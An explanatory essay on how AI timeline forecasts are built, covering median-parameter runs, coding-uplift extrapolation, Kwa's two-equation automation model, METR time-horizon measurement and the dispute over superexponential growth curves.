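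A median-parameter run need not give the median date of the simulations. In the five-step example, a small model with five inputs, the median-parameter run gives 5 years, but the median of the simulations is 6.3 years if the inputs are independent. The two results agree when the inputs are perfectly correlated, or when only one input is uncertain and raising it always moves the date in the same direction. In other models, the median-parameter run can give too late a date. The AI Futures Project warns that the difference is sometimes significant and lists the two results separately.

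Some inputs don't have a useful median. One of the project's April 2025 models allowed three kinds of growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland recalled giving 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and 10% to something slower than exponential. When these are ordered from slowest to fastest, the median is exponential growth, but moving just over five percentage points from exponential to superexponential growth would make the median superexponential. With the other inputs at their medians, the model's date for a superhuman coder was September 2028 with exponential growth and January 2027 with superexponential growth. A small change of opinion could therefore move the date from the median-parameter run by twenty months, but it would hardly change the results of the simulations, which include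 all three kinds of growth in proportion to their probabilities.

The safest comparison for a median-parameter run is with another median-parameter run. The AI Futures Project made this comparison when it replaced the model in December 2025. The new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, between 3.25 and 5 years later than the old one. Some newspapers instead compared the new result with the scenario's 2027, which was a most likely year, and so made the authors' views seem to have changed more than they had. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved by between two and three years, from 2028 to December 2030.

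The gap can also be small. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated how quickly AI's research taste was improving. They estimated that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs.

### Whether to put an early year in the title

People who accept that 2027 was the authors' most likely year still disagree about whether it belonged in the title of AI 2027. One critic found the choice "a bit disingenuous", since Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, and thought 2029 or 2030 would have been more natural. The critic also worried that if 2027 passed uneventfully, many people would conclude that the authors are always wrong and miss the point of the scenario, and thought a later year would have kept it relevant for longer.

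Lifland defended the choice on the two conditions mentioned earlier, that the year should lie between roughly the 15% and 85% dates and that readers should know it is the mode. *AI 2027* met the first condition if Alexander was right that events had about a one in five chance of moving that quickly. It did less well on the second. Harms noted that the warnings about the scenario's pace were "tucked away in a few places", including a footnote. The introduction's note that 2027 was the modal year, and that the authors' medians were somewhat longer, dates from 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The project has since acknowledged that it did not report its old medians very prominently. A year in a title needs a prominent label because many people will see only the title.

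Lifland has also said that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between Kokotajlo's view and the other authors'.

Others defend the early year as a warning. They argue that if a danger could arrive much sooner than most people expect, a responsible forecaster should draw attention to that possibility even if its probability is below 50%. Lifland gave this argument some weight, but said that how widely the scenario would spread was not an explicit factor in choosing the year. A related defence is that a story without unexplained delays is easier to criticise. Someone may expect a project to take six months but be able to list only four months of work, because the other two allow for problems they can't name yet. A colleague who wants to improve the plan will learn more from the four-month list.

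This is a good reason to write such a scenario, but the four-month list is not a forecast of when the project will finish. A warning needs an early date with a stated probability, such as "a one in five chance by the end of 2027", rather than the most likely year. Readers can then see both how soon the danger could come and how likely it is to come later.

Harms predicted in April 2025 that people would later think the scenario had been too fast, because it had left out some unlikely event that then happened. For a while, progress did seem slower than the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. But by November 2026 everyone who wrote the project's latest update thought that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately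 slowed development. Even if it does, that will be only weak evidence about whether 2027 was a good choice for the title in 2025, since an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five.

The dispute has continued over the new forecast. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it fails when they do.

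## How a trend becomes a date

A forecaster can extend a measured trend instead of writing a story step by step. The forecaster chooses a quantity that rises as AI improves, estimates how fast it is growing, and decides what value it will have when the milestone arrives. Simple arithmetic then gives a date. The starting value, growth rate and final value are all uncertain, and putting a range on each gives a distribution of dates.

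The AI Futures Project used to forecast the Automated Coder (AC) from the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. Since August 2026 it has given the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies.

### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the extra speed that AI provides is uplift − 1. The AI Futures Project assumes in its simplest method that this extra speed grows exponentially. If *d* is the time it takes to double, then:

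wait until AC = *d* × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the middle of August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Wait | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|---|
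| 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |

The doubling time matters so much because an error in it scales the whole wait, while an error in today's uplift or the uplift at AC only adds or removes some doublings. If today's uplift is 1.5x instead of 2x, AC needs one more doubling and arrives five months later. Raising the uplift required for AC from 20x to 32x adds three and a half months. Even if today's uplift is only 1.04x, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, AC still arrives in spring 2030, provided the doubling time is 5 months.

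Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that the doubling time is within a factor of 1.5 of Kokotajlo's median. Suppose the forecaster is also 80% confident in each of his medians for the extra speed, today's and the one at AC, to within a factor of two. If the three errors are independent, the 80% interval for the wait runs from about 12 to 35 months, or from August 2027 to July 2029. This range covers only errors in the inputs, not the possibility that the extra speed doesn't grow exponentially.

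### Where the inputs come from

Estimates of today's uplift run from almost nothing to 4x. The lowest come from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. A second experiment began that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, or uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

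METR thinks these figures are probably too low because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. The study also measured open-source developers using late-2025 tools, whereas Kokotajlo needed a figure for AI company engineers in August 2026.

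The highest estimate comes from Anthropic, which asked its technical staff in 2026 how much more productive they were with its Claude Mythos Preview model than with no AI. The geometric mean, the usual average for multipliers, was about 4x. But testing promising ideas still takes computing power, and the company estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold. Staff had also credited the model with several major research contributions, but when the company looked into them, it found that they were smaller than staff had described, or different.

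Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the 4x figure because Anthropic did not explain what it meant. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, distinguishes several possible meanings. AI might be as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings, or as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful. Or last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI, which could be true even if employees did much of it only because AI made it easy. In the first sense, Greenblatt guessed about 1.55x for all technical work and 1.75x for engineering. He said a true 4x in that sense would cut his median wait for AC from 4 years to about 1.3.

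In the simple method, the disagreement about uplift moves the date by ten months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, an uplift of 1.75x gives July 2028 and 4x gives September 2027. Kokotajlo's 2x is much closer to Greenblatt's figure than to Anthropic's.

The doubling time rests mostly on the same kind of survey. The AI Futures Project compared the 4x of April 2026 with 1.25x in September 2025. The speedup beyond 1x had grown twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so the project treated it as a model that would normally have come out later, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought the growth was slower.

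Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift. But if they always overstate the extra speed by the same factor, the factor cancels out and the doubling time is still correct. The bigger problem is that the two surveys may not be comparable. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports the earlier survey, which had only seven participants, six of whom gave numbers for their productivity gain: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The project's 1.25x is the median of these, while its 4x is a geometric mean. The geometric mean of the six is 1.35x, and using geometric means for both surveys lengthens the corrected doubling time from 3.5 months to about 4.

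Other surveys give a wide range of doubling times.

| Respondents and period | Change in (uplift − 1) | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, September 2025 to February 2026 | 0.25 to 1 (medians) | about 2 months |
| Anthropic staff, year to August 2025 | two- to threefold rise, to 0.5 | 8 to 12 months |
| Technical workers, March 2025 to March 2026 | 0.3 to 1 | 7 months |
| Technical workers, March 2026 to March 2027 (expected) | 1 to 1.5 | 21 months |

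The February 2026 figure comes from a survey about Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026). Individual answers ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain. The figure for the year to August 2025 comes from a separate survey, in which Anthropic employees reported a 50% productivity boost. That is twice the median gain the seven researchers reported a month later, so even surveys within one company give different levels.

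The last two rows come from a survey that METR (2026) published in May. METR asked people about the value of their work rather than their speed, and has tentative reasons to think the answers are too high. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the 7-month doubling time puts AC in January 2029. The respondents' expectations for the next year would put it in late 2033, although people often underestimate exponential growth. The range of 3.5 to 8 months in the first table is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't cover everything people have reported.

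The last input, the uplift at AC, comes from the project's full model, which gives 32x in the median case. Kokotajlo lowered this to 20x because companies can use AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people, and the model doesn't account for this.

A reader of the August forecast objected to using any such number, because uplift measures how much faster people work *with* AI, while AC is about what AI can do *without* people. An AI could make engineers a hundred times faster and still produce nothing without them, in which case no company would lay them all off. The objection is logically correct. A very high uplift does suggest that little work is left for people, but the method must also assume that AI will soon take over the rest.

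### Two other ways to set the threshold

The older method uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated chance of success, measured by how long a human expert needs. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median doubling time for the horizon was 4 months and Lifland's was 4.5, both down from 5.5. Kokotajlo also thought AC would need an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person one year. He had earlier required three years, but lowered the figure because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This change removed 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings AC more than six months closer.

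Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, but it is much harder to say which horizon corresponds to AC. If AC required a horizon of a hundred years instead of one, reaching it would take 6.6 more doublings, or over two more years at Kokotajlo's rate. The project's forecasters aren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will keep growing exponentially or grow faster than that.

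The third method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company. The project relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and in August 2026 the index was rising by about 15 points a year. Consistent with this, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. The project expected this growth to slow soon and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year.

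If AC corresponded to thirty times today's revenue (an invented threshold), it would be 18 months away if revenue grew tenfold a year and 23 months away if it grew sixfold. Relating revenue to capability instead of directly to time lets the forecast account for slower data centre construction, or for AI speeding up its own development. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so it could rise a lot without the company's AI becoming much better at coding.

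### What it means that the methods agree

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for AC. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. The agreement shows that his beliefs about uplift, time horizons and revenue are consistent with one another, and that his early date doesn't depend on choosing a particular time horizon for AC, which was the weakest part of the old method.

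The agreement is much weaker evidence that the date is right. In the full model, each method only determines how capable AI has to be to count as an AC. The same assumptions about computing power and software progress then turn that capability into a date, so an error in them would move all three dates together. The methods also depend on some of the same events, since a much better Claude model raises time horizons, Anthropic's revenue and its employees' estimates of their own uplift. The same person chose all the inputs. The project admits that its authors may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift method before he chose his inputs for it.

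Shared errors greatly reduce the value of having several methods. If three estimates have independent errors of the same size, averaging them reduces the typical error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging reduces it by only 11%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that by November 2026, METR's estimates implied AI was already speeding up progress by an amount that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance.

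The project combines the three methods in a weighted mixture, and each author chooses the weights. The authors then adjust the result by judgement. Lifland and colleagues published these forecasts for AC on 16 August 2026, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

| Author | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
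| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts' 10% dates are within five months of one another, their medians span 26 months, and their 90% dates span 40 years. The forecasts are therefore almost the same for anyone preparing for an early arrival.

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the simple calculation's date of May 2028. In the full model, the extra speed takes less and less time to double as AC gets closer, and AI also speeds up the research that improves it. Kokotajlo then moved the model's date one month earlier, because AC would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

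### A model with two equations

The simple uplift method extends a curve without explaining why the curve has that shape. A structural model instead describes the process that produces the growth. Thomas Kwa of METR published a small one in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

- d*S*/d*t* = [*L*/(1 − *f*)]^α · *C*^ζ · *S*^(1−β)
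- *f* = σ(*v* · [ln(*C* · *S*) − ln *E*])

The symbols have these meanings:

- *S* is software efficiency, or how much AI developers get from a given amount of computing power.
- *C* is computing power, so *C* · *S* is effective compute, Kwa's measure of how capable the best AI is.
- *L* is the amount of human labour in AI research.
- *f* is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do.
- α and ζ determine how much research output rises with more labour and with more computing power.
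- β determines how much harder software improvements become as the software gets better.
- *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- *v* determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

The first equation describes how research improves software. Labour and computing power together produce research output, and each unit of output improves the software by a smaller proportion as *S* rises. If β is 0.65, then once software is ten times as efficient, it takes about 4.5 times as much research output to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

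The term *L*/(1 − *f*) comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Kwa assumes that AI does the automated tasks fast enough that they never cause a delay. People can then spend all their time on the other tasks, so the same staff do 1/(1 − *f*) times as much. Automating half of the tasks doubles their output, automating 90% raises it tenfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. The gain then cannot exceed a hundredfold, however fast AI becomes, until AI can also do some of the remaining 1% of tasks.

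Kwa's second equation connects automation to capability and can be rearranged as *f*/(1 − *f*) = (*C* · *S*/*E*)^*v*. Under Amdahl's law, uplift is 1/(1 − *f*), so the left-hand side equals uplift − 1. If effective compute grows exponentially, uplift − 1 does too, so the AI Futures Project's simple method follows from the equation.

Kwa took the inputs from other models and from asking colleagues, and describes them as educated guesses.

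| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of *S* in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| *f* in January 2026 | 25% to 50%, or an uplift of 1.33x to 2x |
| α/(α + ζ), labour's share | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Growth of *L* | 2x a year until 2029, then 10% a year |
| Growth of *C* | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slower |

A rough hand calculation shows where the date comes from. Effective compute initially grows by 5 × 2.6 = 13x a year. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, 1/*v* is 2.85 and *f* starts at 37.5%, so the extra speed starts at 0.6 and doubles about every nine months. It must double 7.4 times to reach 99, its value at 99% automation. If growth stays steady, that takes 5.7 years, until September 2031.

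Kwa's simulations also include slower growth in computing power, the rising difficulty of research and AI's help to researchers. Their median date for 99% automation is mid-2032 or late 2032 (Kwa gives both). By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times today's level.

The same calculation explains most of the gap between Kwa's date and Kokotajlo's. Kwa's range for 1/*v* implies an initial doubling time of 5 to 14 months, so Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end. Kwa's milestone is also harder to reach, because 99% automation means an uplift of 100x instead of 20x. With the middle of Kwa's ranges and a threshold of 20x, the hand calculation gives November 2029.

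Kwa deliberately chose three cautious assumptions. Software efficiency starts out growing 5x a year, with no allowance for time horizons that grow faster than exponentially. People can't make up for a slow task by doing more of the others. And AI never automates every task, since *f* approaches 100% but never reaches it, so an AI that could replace everyone at a company never arrives in this model.

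The date depends most on β and *v*. Setting β to 0.9 delays 99% automation only to 2034, and the date falls after 2036 only if both β and 1/*v* are high. Labour's share matters less because labour and computing power are both growing quickly. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, the rise from 37.5% to 99% automation multiplies effective human labour by 62, but this alone multiplies research output by only about 2.4.

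Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That is a strong conclusion for a model built in about fifteen hours, and Kwa puts little weight on the exact dates. The result still shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require AI to automate everything or develop superhuman research taste.

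### What twenty-five more parameters add

Kwa based this model on the much larger AI Futures Model, which had 33 parameters. Both contain the same loop, in which a rise in effective compute lets AI automate more research, and that research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute again. The larger model divides the loop into more parts.

The model splits computing power between training new AI, running experiments and running AI programmers. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, and the model combines the work of people and AI into total coding labour. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run. The model multiplies that number by research taste, and the result determines how fast software efficiency improves.

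Some small differences between the models have large effects. By default, the curve for coding automation in the AI Futures Model levels off at 105% instead of 100%. The extra 5% has no literal meaning, but it makes the curve cross 100% at a finite level of capability, so AC can arrive. Kwa calls the number somewhat arbitrary.

The larger model also lets extra work on one task partly make up for too little on another. If automated tasks took no time, its default setting would give an uplift of 1/(1 − *f*)^1.5, instead of 1/(1 − *f*) as in Kwa's model. Automating 90% of tasks would then make coding 32 times as fast, rather than 10 times.

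Some questions require the extra detail. Research taste needs about six parameters of its own, but without them a model is of little use for forecasting the period after AC, when coding is already automatic but better judgement could still speed up research. Kwa says the smaller model is suitable for forecasting AC or a Superhuman AI Researcher, but not the time from there to superintelligence. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also began to simulate the leading company's training runs, since new algorithms are of little use until a company trains a model with them. This change somewhat slowed progress after AC in the model, and it also lets the project estimate what would happen if governments limited the computing power available for AI development.

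In a large model, one uncertain input can dominate the result. Kwa found that changing a single parameter, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. Mistakes are also harder to notice in a large model. The project's earlier code assumed that AI was not speeding up research at the present day. This would have made the model's dates for AC too early as AI began to help more, and the authors corrected it in August.

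Despite these differences, the two models gave similar dates at the start of 2026. Kwa's median for 99% automation was in 2032, while the AI Futures Project's medians for AC were late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. Kwa takes this as a sign that the larger model's conclusions still hold in a simpler model. But Kwa borrowed the structure and some of the inputs from the larger model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The usual way to choose between the models would be to backtest them, by running each on older data and checking whether it predicts what happened next. Kwa thinks this is probably impossible for the smaller model, because it mainly models the automation of AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025.

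## Extrapolating beyond what has been measured

A model's calibrated range is the span of dates, inputs and scores over which someone has used data to fit or check it. Forecasts of the Automated Coder (AC) go well outside this range. Many rely on METR's time horizon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But the longest tasks in the suite that METR used until November 2026 take a person about 30 hours, while Kokotajlo thinks an AC must be able to do tasks that take a work-year, or about 2,000 hours. The last six doublings before his threshold therefore lie beyond the longest task.

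### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

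An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = α − β · log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs. A higher α means a more capable AI, and a higher β means its chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

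METR first measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These are 2.45 doublings apart, so β = 1.39/2.45 ≈ 0.57. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by 43%, and by this curve, GPT-5 has about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

The horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, not how long it works. GPT-5 also does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. If repeated attempts were independent, an AI would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks,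 but it actually does so on 83%. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and a better estimate requires more tasks.

METR's last step is to plot each AI's horizon against its release date. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best AIs had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Where the scale runs out

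To find the task length at which an AI's chance of success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the AI often fails. By 2026 it was running out of them. In May it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person at least 16 hours. METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

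The top of the interval is 3.4 times the estimate, while the bottom is a little over half of it. The suite can show that Mythos Preview handles most ten-hour tasks, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the AI could handle fifty-hour ones. If the horizon doubles every four months, starting from 55 hours instead of 16 makes every later milestone seven months earlier, and starting from 8.5 hours makes each one almost four months later.

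Claude Opus 4.6 caused the same difficulty a few months earlier, with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too conservative, but warned that METR's tasks could no longer distinguish well between AIs at this level.

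Adding long tasks does narrow the interval. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon then fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest. If those estimated times are all too high or all too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

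Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people matter less if they affect all tasks equally. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. That would not affect the growth rate, but it would change the distance to a fixed threshold by 1.2 doublings, or about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the growth rate. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, it has underestimated the length of those tasks in particular.

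METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the scale by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the strongest AIs, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

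The results were worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The AIs were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The full title of METR's update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Long tasks are expensive to write, and timing people on them costs even more. In a note for METR, one of the method's main authors also described a problem with automatic scoring. AI companies train their models heavily on tasks that a program can score, so a benchmark made of such tasks tends to overestimate performance on real work. Asking people to judge the results avoids this but is slower, and their judgements can differ.

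### How far a straight line can be trusted

Forecasters usually plot the logarithm of the horizon against time, so that steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. Statistics has a standard formula for the error of a prediction from such a line:

SE = *s* · √[1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²]

The line is fitted to *n* measurements at dates *xᵢ*, whose average is *x̄*, and *s* is the typical distance of a measurement from the line. The prediction is for date *x*₀. Inside the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of individual AIs, 1/*n* for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with the square of the distance between *x*₀ and *x̄*, because an error in the slope has more effect further from the middle of the data.

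Suppose METR had measured one AI every three months for three years, 13 in all, with a typical scatter of half a doubling around the trend line. The standard error of a prediction from that line would be 0.56 doublings at the date of the last measurement and 1.03 doublings four and a half years later. With a doubling time of four months, the 80% interval for the date of reaching a given time horizon would widen from about three months either way to about six.

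That is a very small error for a date so far ahead. The formula gives it because it assumes that the line stays straight and that the forecaster has chosen the right stretch of data. METR's January figures give quite different slopes for different starting years, so the time needed for the seven doublings from 16 hours to one work-year depends on which starting year the forecaster picks.

| Measurements used | Doubling time | Seven doublings |
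|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 45 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 30 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 20 months |

Under METR's original trend, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If it instead doubled every 3.6 months from one working week in November 2026, it would reach one working month in the middle of 2027.

### The shape of the curve

The dates spread out much further if the doubling time itself keeps changing. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours and the first doubling takes four months. After that, each doubling might take as long as the one before, or 10% less time, or 10% more. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

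- 4*n* months if growth is exponential
- 40 · (1 − 0.9^*n*) months if each doubling is 10% shorter
- 40 · (1.1^*n* − 1) months if each doubling is 10% longer

A horizon of one work-year is 7 doublings away, and one of 100 work-years is 13.6.

| Each doubling takes | Horizon after 6 months | Horizon after 12 months | Time to 1 work-year | Time to 100 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 47 hours | 167 hours | 21 months | 30 months |
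| The same time | 45 hours | 128 hours | 28 months | 54 months |
| 10% more time | 44 hours | 108 hours | 38 months | 106 months |

Six months of new data would hardly help to choose between these three curves. Their predictions for that point differ by about three hours, while METR's interval for Mythos Preview is more than 46 hours wide. Even after a year, all three predicted horizons would fit inside an interval of the same relative width. But the curves reach 100 work-years at dates more than six years apart, while the regression formula gives an error of about six months either way.

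The range is narrower if the extrapolation starts from the November figures of 40 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months. One work-year is then 16 to 26 months away, and 100 work-years are 26 to 80 months away.

Older measurements give some evidence that the doubling time has already shortened. In METR's January figures, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has one of 60 minutes. That is 4.1 doublings in 23 months, or 5.6 months each. The next four doublings, up to Mythos Preview in April 2026, took about 3.5 months each. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the result would be almost exactly this change.

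A single jump in speed would also explain why recent doublings were shorter. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024 and a 90% acceleration in Epoch's own capabilities index in April 2024, around when companies began to build reasoning models and rely more on reinforcement learning. If that change happened once, the horizon should now grow exponentially at the new rate. If progress is speeding up continuously, the next doublings will be shorter still. Three horizons are too few to tell which is happening, especially as the last one, Mythos Preview's, is so uncertain. If its true value is at the bottom of its interval, the recent doublings took 4.5 months each.

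METR itself fits an exponential. In March 2025 it found that this fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because growth shows no sign yet of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### The dispute over the superexponential curve

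The AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast gave a large share of its probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, the blogger titotal objected that the forecasters had little evidence for this curve, that it fitted past horizons badly when extended backwards, and that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not match the curve in the model.

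The superexponential curve also makes the date depend very little on what AI can do today, so a forecaster who adopts it has settled most of the answer before looking at any measurement. With a first doubling of four months, all the doublings together take 4/0.1 = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. Lowering the starting horizon a millionfold, from 16 hours to about a twentieth of a second, would delay a horizon of 100 work-years by only eight months. On an exponential, the same change would delay it by almost seven years.

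Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found some mistakes and communication problems, most of which they would fix, and paid a $500 bounty. They did not accept that the criticisms overturned their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland first wrote that the corrections would not move their median much, but later added that they plausibly would.

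There is a good argument for some acceleration. An AI that can do everything a person can do should be able to finish tasks of any length, so its horizon is infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This can happen in METR's equation, where the horizon is 2^(α/β) and goes to infinity if β falls to zero. A β of zero means that longer tasks are no harder for the AI than shorter ones.

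The argument does not show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Growth could stay exponential until the horizon reaches ten years and only then become faster. The note for METR accepts the argument but notes that there is little data on the effect's strength, even though this one input can move AC by more than twenty years in the AI Futures Model. Titotal was right that a fixed 10% was far too definite, but a pure exponential is also a definite assumption.

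Early results have not settled the matter either. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose superexponential curve put that horizon at four hours by the end of the year. Six months later, Opus 4.6 made Cotra's forecast look too slow, though she had forecast the 50% horizon rather than the 80% horizon.

### Whether any horizon equals an Automated Coder

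Even a forecaster who knew the curve exactly would have to choose the horizon at which AC arrives to get a date, and how much that choice shifts the date depends on the curve. Returning to Kokotajlo's earlier threshold of three years would add 3 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, 6 months if growth is exponential, and 13 months if each doubling takes 10% more time than the last.

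It isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. The note for METR raises two possibilities, that an AI with one could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job with no supervision. We can't tell which from METR's tasks, because none involves an exchange with a person, while most projects that take months require people to work together. The tasks also come with all the information needed to do them. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might finish it much sooner.

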